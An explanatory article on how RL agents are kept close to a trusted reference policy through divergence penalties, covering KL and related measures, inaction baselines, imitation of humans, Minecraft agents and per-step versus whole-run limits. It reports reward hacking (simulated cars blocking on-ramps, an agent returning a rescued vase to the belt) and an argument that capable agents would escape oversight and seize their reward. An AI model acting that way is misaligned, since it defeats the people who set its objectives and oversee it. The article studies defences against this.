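# How a reference policy behaves in states that only the optimized agent reaches

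## Reference policies and limits on divergence

A reference policy is a way of behaving that the designers of an artificial agent trust, at least in some respects, and that they keep the agent close to while it pursues a goal. Its best-known use is in training chatbots. Developers first train a language model to imitate human text. They then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's behavior to earn more of a numerical reward, and subtract from that reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its imitative starting point. Researchers have proposed similar methods for agents that act over many steps. Any such design needs a measure of how far apart two ways of behaving are, called a divergence, and a penalty or a limit on it.

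### States, actions and occupancy

A small example, a household robot that shops for apples, comes from *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post by SatisfIA, a research project hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The robot starts the day at home. It can walk to the market, which always works, take the bus, which arrives before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and the episode ends.

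"At home" and "at the market" are states. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Walking, taking the bus and buying one pack are actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the person who used to do the shopping walked on 30% of days, took the bus on 60% and stayed at home on 10%, and that at the market she bought one pack nine times out of ten. Those percentages are a policy, which we use as the reference below. A trajectory is the full record of one run, such as home, bus, market, one pack. Under her policy, this trajectory has probability 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.36. Researchers also call a run of a policy a rollout.

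A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. The shopper makes one decision a day at home and, on average, 0.3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.7 decisions a day at the market, so the market accounts for 0.7/1.7, or 41%, of her decisions. A robot that copied her purchases exactly but always walked would make 50% of its decisions at the market, because its choice at home would take it there more often.

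For tasks without a fixed end, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the occupancy measure with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later steps less weight:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward.

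### Why designers tie an agent to a reference

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues note that a self-driving car's reward would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, which is measurable and correlates with the real aim in ordinary circumstances. In a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among many human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because in normal driving higher speeds mean shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

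In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example, speed correlated with commute time in the states that human-like driving produces. Optimizing for speed took the cars out of those states and led them to park on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. The true objective was negative total commute time. The reference policy, based on a standard model of human behavior, scored about −2,280, and the speed-maximizing policy scored −57,380. A third policy, which also pursued speed but was penalized for departing from the reference policy's action probabilities, scored −1,330, better than the reference itself. That score came from the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who cannot measure the true objective has no direct way to find the best one. In all five of their environments, the policy that optimized the proxy without a penalty scored below the reference.

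Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) address a more serious failure. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, they argue that a sufficiently capable agent would have an incentive to escape human oversight and seize control of its own reward, if its actions allowed it to. They consider keeping the agent near a familiar policy a reasonable attempt at avoiding catastrophe, though the agent then gives up the best-scoring policies, including any that are both unusual and good.

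The argument depends on the reference policy making the worst outcomes rare. Cohen and colleagues call a reference policy "trusted" if designers can rely on it to avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry them, even if they don't approve of everything it does.

### What serves as a reference

The divergences below require probabilities from the reference policy. A human demonstrator is the natural candidate for that policy, but people supply only actions. For example, the shopper can provide a diary of past trips but can't state her exact chance of taking the bus on a future morning.

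In practice, designers mostly use a model trained to predict what humans do, such as the language model that has only learned to continue human text. The human-like driving policy in the traffic simulator serves the same purpose but is simpler and built by hand. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the trusted policy, which is the people, from the base policy, which is the model that stands in for them. Limiting divergence from the model limits divergence from the people only to the extent that the model predicts them correctly.

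The reference policy can also be an earlier version of the agent. In chatbot training, the imitative model is both a model of humans and an earlier version of the agent. Some training algorithms keep each updated policy close to the previous one, mainly to keep learning stable. Since that reference changes as the agent does, limiting each update sets no fixed bound on how much the agent can change over many updates.

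The fourth option for a reference policy is to do nothing. This policy puts probability 1 on a single action, so three of the four measures below become infinite if the agent does anything else. Designers who use inaction as their baseline therefore tend to compare the resulting states of the world instead of the action probabilities.

### Four measures of divergence

Let $\rho$ be the reference and $\pi$ the agent. At the market, the shopper buys one pack with probability 0.9 and two packs with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent chooses each option with probability 0.5.

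Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the largest gap between the two policies in the probability of any event:

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.5-0.9|+|0.5-0.1|\big)=0.4.$$

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected logarithm of the probability ratio when the agent does the choosing:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51\ \text{nats}.$$

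A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as the evidence for the agent that an observer should expect to gain when the agent is in control but the observer does not know which of the two policies is acting.

Chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm. It is the expected ratio under the agent, minus one:

$$0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}-1\approx 1.78.$$

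The maximum density ratio is the largest factor by which the agent makes any outcome more likely than the reference does, here 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The measures give different results when the reference almost never takes an action that the agent often takes. In the table, the agent keeps its even split, and only the shopper's habit changes.

| Reference's probability of two packs | Total variation | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
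|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.78 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.499 | 2.76 | 249 | 500 |
| 0 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Total variation barely distinguishes rare actions from actions the reference never takes. A limit of 0.01 would allow the agent to do something the reference never does once in a hundred times. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the agent's own objective gain probability, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. By contrast, if the KL divergence is finite, the agent never takes an action that is impossible under the reference. This guarantee depends on the order of the arguments. With the reference first, the KL divergence for the bottom row of the table would be only 0.69 nats.

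KL divergence can stay small even when the agent makes a rare action much more likely, because it counts only the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy takes an action with probability one in a million, and the agent raises this to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is then about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and the maximum ratio is 10,000. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because its penalty grows exponentially with the log-ratio, while KL's grows linearly.

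Designers can put a price on divergence or set a ceiling for it. With a price $\lambda$ on KL, the agent maximizes its expected proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, and for a single choice the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \rho(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}.$$

Under a fixed penalty on divergence, the agent's policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted toward reward. If two packs earn a reward of 1 and one pack earns 0, a penalty coefficient of about 0.455 multiplies the reference's 0.1 weight on two packs by nine, which gives the even split above. A divergence budget instead limits the total divergence over an episode or a lifetime. Cohen and colleagues turned to a budget after they had trouble with a fixed coefficient. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a coefficient large enough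 to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

### Agents that aim for a target

Some designers prefer agents that don't maximize at all. The SatisfIA project works on agents that are given an aspiration, a target level or range that some quantity must meet in expectation. Its example is a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world output. A satisficing agent, by contrast, must reach at least a certain level and may still go on to maximize.

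An aspiration can be met in many ways. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes several ways for the robot to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The robot can walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It can always take the bus and, when it gets there, buy two packs a quarter of the time. It can also draw lots in the morning between the policy that brings the most apples and the policy that brings the fewest, with probabilities 5/12 and 7/12. This last method is merely odd for apples, but the post points out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial mean temperature could use it to run a carefully weighted lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

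So the agent needs another rule, and minimizing divergence from a reference policy is an obvious candidate. The KL divergences from the shopper's habits, summed over the whole trip, are as follows.

| Policy with an average of 2.5 apples | KL from the shopper (nats) |
|---|---|
| Lottery between most and fewest apples | 2.13 |
| Walk or stay at home, always one pack | 1.02 |
| Always the bus, sometimes two packs | 0.57 |
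| Least divergence possible | 0.01 |

The shopper averages 2.31 apples. The policy in the last row reaches 2.5 by changing each of her habits slightly. It walks on about 34% of days, takes the bus on 59%, and buys two packs 14% of the time. The lottery does worst, which is the desired result.

SatisfIA considers such a criterion but gives it a minor role. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) write that a designer with access to a default policy, for example one learned by watching humans, "might want" the agent to act similarly. They propose the expected total KL divergence over the rest of the episode as an easy measure. Their algorithm picks candidate actions before it settles their probabilities, so the formula needs a rough guess for the probability of the action being considered, such as 1/3 when there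 is a single quantity to hit. They use the term "reference policies" for extreme policies that mark out which targets are feasible, and which don't need to be trusted. The list of loss terms in the project's SatisfIA code also includes KL deviation from a reference policy, alongside the variance of the result, the disorder that the agent could cause, its power, and random noise.

Dima and colleagues also advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, because they distrust optimization. They suggest using a weighted mix of criteria to make safer-looking actions more probable without dictating the choice. They add that picking at random among adequate actions may itself improve safety, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. A commenter from within SatisfIA is less confident of this, because unsafe ways of meeting a goal might be too common for uniform random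 choice to avoid, which is a reason to select by safety criteria after all. In 2024 the project described itself as exploratory and without clear conclusions, and the paper reports no test of the default-policy criterion.

Some work on language models also combines targets with reference policies. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing when a model generates its answer, and proves an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference, a fine-tuned model. The bound is proportional to the largest possible reward.

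### Two different sets of states

The penalty in chatbot training, and its counterpart for agents that act over many steps, is an average over states:

$$\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The limit compares the two policies in the states that the agent reaches, with weights $\mu_\pi(s)$. But people trust the reference because they watched it act, or collected its record, in the states that it reaches by itself, with weights $\mu_\rho(s)$. The robot that always walks makes 50% of its decisions at the market, against 41% for the reference, and the shopper's diary covers the market well. Over a longer task, the agent may spend much of its time in states where $\mu_\rho(s)$ is close to zero. A divergence of zero in such a state means that the agent does whatever the reference would do there, but the designer still has to find out what that is.

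## What the reference does in a state it would not have entered

Designers may have no record of how the reference behaves in a given state for any of several reasons. Whether a limit on divergence keeps the agent out of that state depends on the reason.

### Four kinds of unvisited state

Some states have probability zero under the reference. The shopper never drives, for example, so her policy never puts her behind the wheel. If the agent's KL divergence from the reference is finite, the agent can't enter such a state, because it would have to take an action that the reference never takes, which would make the divergence infinite.

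Other states have a tiny but positive probability. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) give an example from the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to attack succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. If that policy were the reference, an agent that collected a log on every attempt would diverge from it by 60 × ln 2, or about 42 nats. This divergence is large but finite, so a high enough limit on divergence permits it, even though nobody will ever have observed what the coin-tossing policy does once it has a log.

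The reference also reaches some states that nobody tested. Suppose the shopper kept her diary only from April to September, so it doesn't record how she walks to the market on icy pavements in January. Tests can also miss a state by chance. Baker and colleagues averaged their Minecraft model's results over 2,500 hour-long games. A situation that arises once in 10,000 games has only a 22% chance of appearing in that many. The agent incurs no penalty for visiting such a state if it goes there no more often than the reference does.

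A learned reference may have seen a state many times in its training data and still rarely reach it when acting alone. Baker and colleagues' model trained on videos of people smelting iron in furnaces, but when it played alone, it never completed all the steps of smelting. Even with the crafting table, a much simpler item, the model made only 0.19 an hour, while skilled players made 5.44. The training data therefore shows what people do at a crafting table much more fully than tests show what the model does there.

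A finite KL divergence from the reference rules out only states that the reference reaches with probability zero. A neural network reference usually gives every action some probability, because its last layer turns scores into probabilities that are all positive, even for actions no demonstrator took. Baker and colleagues describe a situation in which half the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A model that decides on each of the four keys independently will press each one half the time, making all 16 combinations equally likely. People use only two of those combinations, so the model does something else 87.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making their model choose combinations of keys. But a finite divergence from such a model doesn't rule out behavior that is impossible for the people it imitates.

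### The per-step safety argument

A designer who limits the divergence at each step can argue for the agent's safety as follows.

1. The reference acts acceptably in every state that the agent reaches.
2. In each of those states, the agent acts almost as the reference would.
3. Almost acceptable actions add up to an acceptable outcome.

The limit is supposed to ensure that premise 2 holds, and it does if it applies in every state separately. A limit on the average is weaker, because an average of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 1 nat in states that take up 1% of the agent's time. Premise 3 depends on how small deviations accumulate over a run.

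Designers test the reference in the states it reaches by itself. When an agent reaches other states, premise 1 is an extrapolation and can fail in three ways.

The reference may act badly in the new state. A driver from a warm country may brake hard on ice every time, because that is her habit.

The reference's action may also be undefined or arbitrary. The natural way to read a policy off a record of behavior is to divide the frequency of a state-action pair by the frequency of the state. For a state of probability zero this gives

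$$\rho(a\mid s)=\frac{P_\rho(s,a)}{P_\rho(s)}=\frac{0}{0},$$

so every possible action is consistent with everything the reference would ever do. A neural network still returns definite probabilities there, but no demonstration fixed them.

An action that is harmless in the reference's usual states may also be harmful in the new one. For example, a shopper who usually steps off the bus after it has stopped could be hurt by doing the same while it is moving. This fault is the hardest to anticipate because the reference behaves exactly as it did in its tests.

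### Doing nothing in a moving car

Inaction looks like the reference that least needs testing. Research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent causes while it pursues its task, has often relied on it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

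Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state that some default behavior would have produced, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

One possible baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start of the episode. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a toy environment where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation under the penalty. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put the vase back.

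The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent then incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it receives the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Every penalty that used this baseline did well in the vase environment. To catch delayed harm, the method also projects both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing from then on.

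The stepwise baseline applies the inaction policy from whatever state the agent has reached, even if an agent that did nothing from the start would never have reached it. If the agent is already driving a car, for example, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel rather than leaving the car in the garage.

Krakovna and colleagues raise the driving case among the open problems at the end of their paper. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash from any point. They use the case to show that the penalty does not count side effects that inaction would also have caused, so the agent could spill coffee in the car without being penalized. Once the car has crashed, a clean interior is out of reach in both branches, and there is no deviation between them. In the version that follows both branches forward, only the steps before the crash count. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash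 three steps away, those steps carry 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the total weight.

The original example is therefore about a penalty that fails to register harm. It doesn't imply that the agent will crash, because the penalty doesn't require the agent to imitate inaction. The same example is more damaging to the per-step safety argument, which does require imitation. An agent that stayed close to inaction at 90 km/h would travel 25 meters for every second it didn't steer.

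Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a car on a highway. They add that even inaction from the start of the episode is unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but consider it hard to define such a default without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy designed by experts, though designing one takes time and isn't always feasible, and they call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Testing in the garage could not have revealed the problem with inaction, because inaction is harmless there.

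### Copying someone with different abilities

A human is an attractive reference because a human knows to avoid obvious mistakes, such as letting go of the wheel while driving. But an agent usually can't do everything a human can, so it can end up in states the human would not have entered. The researcher Paul Christiano discusses this problem in several essays on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. One of them, *Against mimicry*, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

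Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears. For instance, he clarifies what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation by proposing that the user operate the machine by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as the machine's. Her action is then well defined in any state where she can take the controls.

His objection concerns a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The four measures of divergence give the following results for stacking slowly and for failing like the person.

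| Robot's behavior | Total variation | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.0 | 19 | 20 |
| Always stacks slowly | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

By every measure, constant failure is a better imitation of the person than slow success, which the person never shows. The designer wants slow success, and it is the only good outcome the agent can reach, but the limit that keeps the agent out of states of probability zero excludes it. Christiano concludes in the Arbital essay that imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would, and that users shouldn't want such a guarantee.

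The result is less extreme if slow success is very rare but possible. Suppose the person stacks slowly once in a million trials, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for a finished pile. By the reweighting formula for a fixed penalty, slow stacking becomes more likely than failure when $10^{-6}e^{1/\lambda}$ exceeds 0.05, which happens when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is below about 0.09. With any larger coefficient, the robot mostly knocks over its blocks.

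A gap in abilities can do more harm than a collapsed pile when the human's first step is good only because of the steps that follow. Suppose a plumber replaces a corroded pipe by cutting out the old section and soldering in a new one. A robot that can cut but not solder copies her first step perfectly, with a divergence of zero, and leaves the house without a working pipe. The plumber doesn't start jobs she can't finish, so her record contains no example of what to do after cutting out a pipe she can't replace. If she were operating the robot by remote control and knew its limits, she would probably not make the cut.

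Christiano's own proposed remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to carry out the task in a way that the machine can copy. An evaluator, itself a learning system, tries to tell the human's work from the machine's. The human and the machine each try to pass for the other, but the human must always complete the task. In the block example, the person would learn to take ten seconds, so slow success would become part of the reference.

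The method works only for tasks that both parties can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, both can move, but they have no common way of moving. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano observes that researchers already do something similar without planning to, since they choose tasks and methods that existing systems can imitate. This weakens the objection for demonstrations made for a robot, but less so for models trained on text or video that people produced for each other.

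### A Minecraft agent in front of a furnace

Baker and colleagues' Minecraft project at OpenAI used a reference of this kind. The researchers started with about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video, which showed the screen but not the players' keypresses. A separate model, trained on 1,962 hours of play with recorded keypresses, inferred the missing actions. The researchers then trained a "foundation model" to predict what players do next. When it played by itself, the model collected logs, made planks and sometimes built a crafting table, which is needed to make most tools, but it went no further. It had copied the opening steps of a longer human plan but could not carry out the rest, which does no harm in Minecraft.

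Baker and colleagues then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Episodes lasted ten minutes, though skilled players usually need more than twenty to get that far. A KL penalty kept the agent close to a frozen copy of the pretrained policy. For that policy, they tried both the foundation model and an "early-game model", trained further on videos of the first minutes of play.

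| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Occasional sticks, but never a reliable supply of logs |
| Foundation model | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game model | Yes | The whole sequence |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The most successful agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding figures for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

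Both penalized agents reached states that their references hardly ever reached alone, such as standing at a furnace with iron ore. The researchers wanted an agent in such a state to act like the pretrained policy, not at random, until it learned which action was better. The agent that started from the early-game model learned to smelt the ore, but the one that started from the foundation model did not. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt even when it had all the materials. How useful a reference was in a state it rarely reached thus depended on details of its training that were not obvious from its play alone, since both models stopped at the same simple items before reinforcement learning.

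Human habits also helped where the reward was misleading. The quickest way to earn the reward for stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table needed for the next tool. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on the project, says the pretrained policy was valuable partly because people plan ahead and keep the tools they will need. Here the reference's actions reflected a consideration that the reward left out, which is what designers hope for from a trusted policy.

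The penalty was meant to keep the agent close to the reference only temporarily. Its weight started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each round of training, so it fell to about 0.027 after some 4,000 rounds. Baker and colleagues had found that a high weight kept the agent from optimizing its reward, while a low weight failed to protect the skills it had learned from people. They reduced the weight over time so that the agent could eventually maximize reward, however far this took it from the pretrained policy. A designer who wanted a safety limit would have no reason to relax it as the agent became more capable.

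Their formula also puts the pretrained policy first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order used above for safety limits. Putting it first penalizes the agent for no longer doing things that the pretrained policy does. This suits the goal of keeping the agent from forgetting skills before it has had a chance to use them.

The comparison with an unpenalized agent is suggestive but not conclusive. That agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, which Baker and colleagues attribute to forgetting. But each result comes from a single training run, and the unpenalized agent also had a lower learning rate, the best of five they tried. They suspect that the penalty helped partly by preventing overly large changes early in training, a benefit that doesn't depend on what the reference does at a furnace. Their results measure items, not harm. They are evidence that a reference can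 be useful in states it rarely enters, which is a weaker claim than premise 1.

### An attentive human in a strange state

Premise 1 requires only that the reference behave acceptably in the states the agent reaches, even if the reference has never visited them. People often behave acceptably in situations they would never have chosen. A careful driver doesn't intend to skid, but if the car skids she will try to regain control. She may also stop, ask for help or decline to continue, which are sensible responses in many unfamiliar states. A policy of doing nothing or tossing a coin doesn't choose its response to suit the state, so the failures of such simple references don't show that a capable human would fail too.

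In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one is wrong. Their claim concerns imitators, which have no separate reward to pursue. But an agent that optimizes a reward while staying within some distance of an imitator can seek out unusual states because they yield high reward.

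In the discussion of the online post *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter shares another's concern that people, and therefore imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Even an attentive person may lack relevant experience or enough time to think.

Even for a reliable human, "what the reference would do" in a strange state has two meanings. A designer could put an attentive driver in a car that has ended up on the pavement and see what she does. Or the designer could look at all the drivers who get there by themselves and predict what they do next. Suppose one driver in a thousand is drunk, that a drunk driver ends up on the pavement once in a hundred trips, and that a sober one does so once in a million. Then about 91% of the drivers on the pavement are drunk:

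$$\frac{0.001\times 0.01}{0.001\times 0.01+0.999\times 0.000001}\approx 0.91.$$

A model that predicts human drivers from what it can observe would be right to predict mostly drunk driving from such a state, even if most of its training data came from sober drivers. The defense based on an attentive human requires the other meaning, which Christiano's remote control provides.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a way to get that kind of answer in the agent's own states. At random moments, or when another system suspects an error, the machine pauses before acting. The human overseer then has time to understand the situation and produces her own action without seeing the one the machine proposed. Her answers are direct evidence about premise 1 because they come from states the agent has reached. The pause is practical for tasks like writing an explanatory document, which is Arbital's example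 in that essay, but not for a car that is already moving.

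## Per-step and trajectory-level divergence

A limit on divergence can apply to each decision or to whole runs. An agent can closely match its reference at every decision and still produce runs that the reference would almost never produce. An exact rule connects the two measures, so a designer can calculate how far a small per-step allowance lets the agent diverge over a whole run.

### The sum rule

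The probability of a trajectory is a product. The environment supplies the starting state and the result of each action, and the policy supplies the actions:

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The reference acts in the same environment, so the formula for $P_\rho$ contains the same factors $p$. They cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\rho(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

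The trajectory-level KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the agent's runs. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average of each term is the per-step divergence in whatever state the agent has reached by then:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\|P_\rho)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

The rule appears in several fields. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for control problems with Gaussian noise, noting that "the dynamics and initial state distribution cancel". Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove it for conversations, where the other person's replies take the place of the environment's transitions. Such a penalty therefore applies to a chatbot's own words but not to the replies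 they prompt.

The shopping robot that always takes the bus and buys two packs a quarter of the time illustrates the sum. Always taking the bus contributes ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Its choice at the market has a divergence of 0.09 nats, but the robot gets there only two times out of three, so that choice contributes 0.06 nats, for a total of 0.57. The unreliable bus affects how often the robot reaches the market, but adds no divergence itself because it was just as unreliable for the shopper.

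The transition probabilities cancel only if both policies act through the same body. In the block-stacking example, the same commands would lead to different results for the person and the slower robot. The transition probabilities would then stay in the ratio, and the trajectories could diverge even if the commands agreed at every step.

For a task of fixed length, the average penalty over the agent's states is the trajectory-level divergence divided by the number of steps. This relation no longer holds with a discount factor. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the trajectory-level divergence and arrives at a per-step penalty with the same discount as the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a departure from the reference policy after 400 steps has 1.8% of its full weight in the penalty, so the agent can depart late in a run with very little penalty.

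### A slight tilt for 400 steps

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves one place right or left at each step. The reference steps right with probability 0.5 and the agent with probability 0.6. The cost per step is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.0201\ \text{nats}.$$

Over 400 steps, the per-step divergence adds up to 8.05 nats. An observer would learn almost nothing from one step about which policy was acting, but after 400 steps the evidence would typically favor the agent by about 3,100 to 1.

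The agent gains 0.2 places per step on average, so its mean final position after 400 steps is 80. The reference's mean final position is 0, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so the agent's mean is four standard deviations above the reference's. The agent ends at 80 or beyond about half the time, while the reference does so in about one run in 27,000. A designer who tested the reference 10,000 times should expect 0.4 such runs.

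The agent need not be a reward maximizer to behave like this. Suppose instead that it has the aspiration "average final position 80" and chooses the policy with the least trajectory-level divergence from the reference. That policy is exactly the constant tilt. To see why, call the tilted policy $\nu$. A run that ends at position $x$ contains $200+x/2$ steps to the right and $200-x/2$ to the left, so

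$$\ln\frac{P_\nu(\tau)}{P_\rho(\tau)}=\Big(200+\frac{x}{2}\Big)\ln 1.2+\Big(200-\frac{x}{2}\Big)\ln 0.8.$$

The right-hand side is a straight-line function of $x$. Its average therefore depends only on the average of $x$, and equals 8.05 for every policy $\pi$ that meets the aspiration. Splitting the logarithm of $P_\pi/P_\rho$ at $P_\nu$ then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\|P_\rho)=\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\|P_\nu)+8.05.$$

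The remaining divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce the same runs. Every other policy that averages 80 therefore diverges more from the reference than $\nu$ does, even if it uses its current position or past steps. Walking right for 80 steps and then copying the reference gives a divergence of 80 × ln 2, or 55 nats. Walking right all the way in a fifth of runs and copying the reference in the rest also gives 55 nats.

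In the apple example, the least-divergence rule selected small changes to the shopper's habits over a strange lottery. It also selects small changes on the line, but these take a typical run to the edge of what the tests cover. The target is part of the problem, since no policy can average 80 if all its runs end in familiar places. The designer would have seen this problem from the total divergence of 8.05 nats, but not from the per-step figure of 0.0201 nats.

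### One turn at a fork

Now suppose a task of 1,000 steps begins at a fork. The reference takes a side road 1% of the time. The agent always takes it, and after that the two policies act identically. The choice at the fork contributes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence, and the later steps contribute none. The average is 0.0046 nats per step, less than a quarter of the drifting agent's, yet this agent makes 99.9% of its decisions on the side road.

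| | Drift, 400 steps | Fork, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest divergence at any step (nats) | 0.0201 | 4.6 |
| Average divergence per step (nats) | 0.0201 | 0.0046 |
| Total over the run (nats) | 8.05 | 4.6 |
| How often the reference gets there | 1 run in 27,000 | 1 run in 100 |

A limit of 0.05 nats on each decision would let the agent take the side road at the fork at most 5.5% of the time, but it would allow the drift. An average limit of 0.01 nats per step would allow the agent's behavior at the fork but not the drift. A total limit of 4 nats for the whole run rules out both. An average limit also caps the total, but that cap grows with the length of the task, so 0.01 nats per step allows 10 nats over 1,000 steps. The agent may use all 10 on a single decision, which is enough to take with certainty an action that the reference takes once in 22,000 times.

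The total also indicates how many runs on the side road the tests are likely to contain. Ten thousand test runs would include about 100, so the designer would have some record of what the reference does there. If the reference took the road once in a million runs, the turn would add 13.8 nats to the total, which is still only 0.0138 per step, and the tests would almost certainly contain no example.

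But the total does not measure how long the agent stays in unusual states. If the same fork came ten steps before the end, it would still add 4.6 nats, even though the agent would spend only about 1% of its time on the side road.

Something like the fork occurs in language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In text written by one version, SimpleRL, its predictions were nearly identical to the original model's at more than 98% of positions. For another, DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty, the figure was 83%.

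The researchers then had the original model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and inserted SimpleRL's token choices where the two models disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the same level as SimpleRL. In the opposite direction, fewer than 30 of the original model's choices lowered SimpleRL's accuracy back to 8%. Most of these replacement tokens looked reasonable in context.

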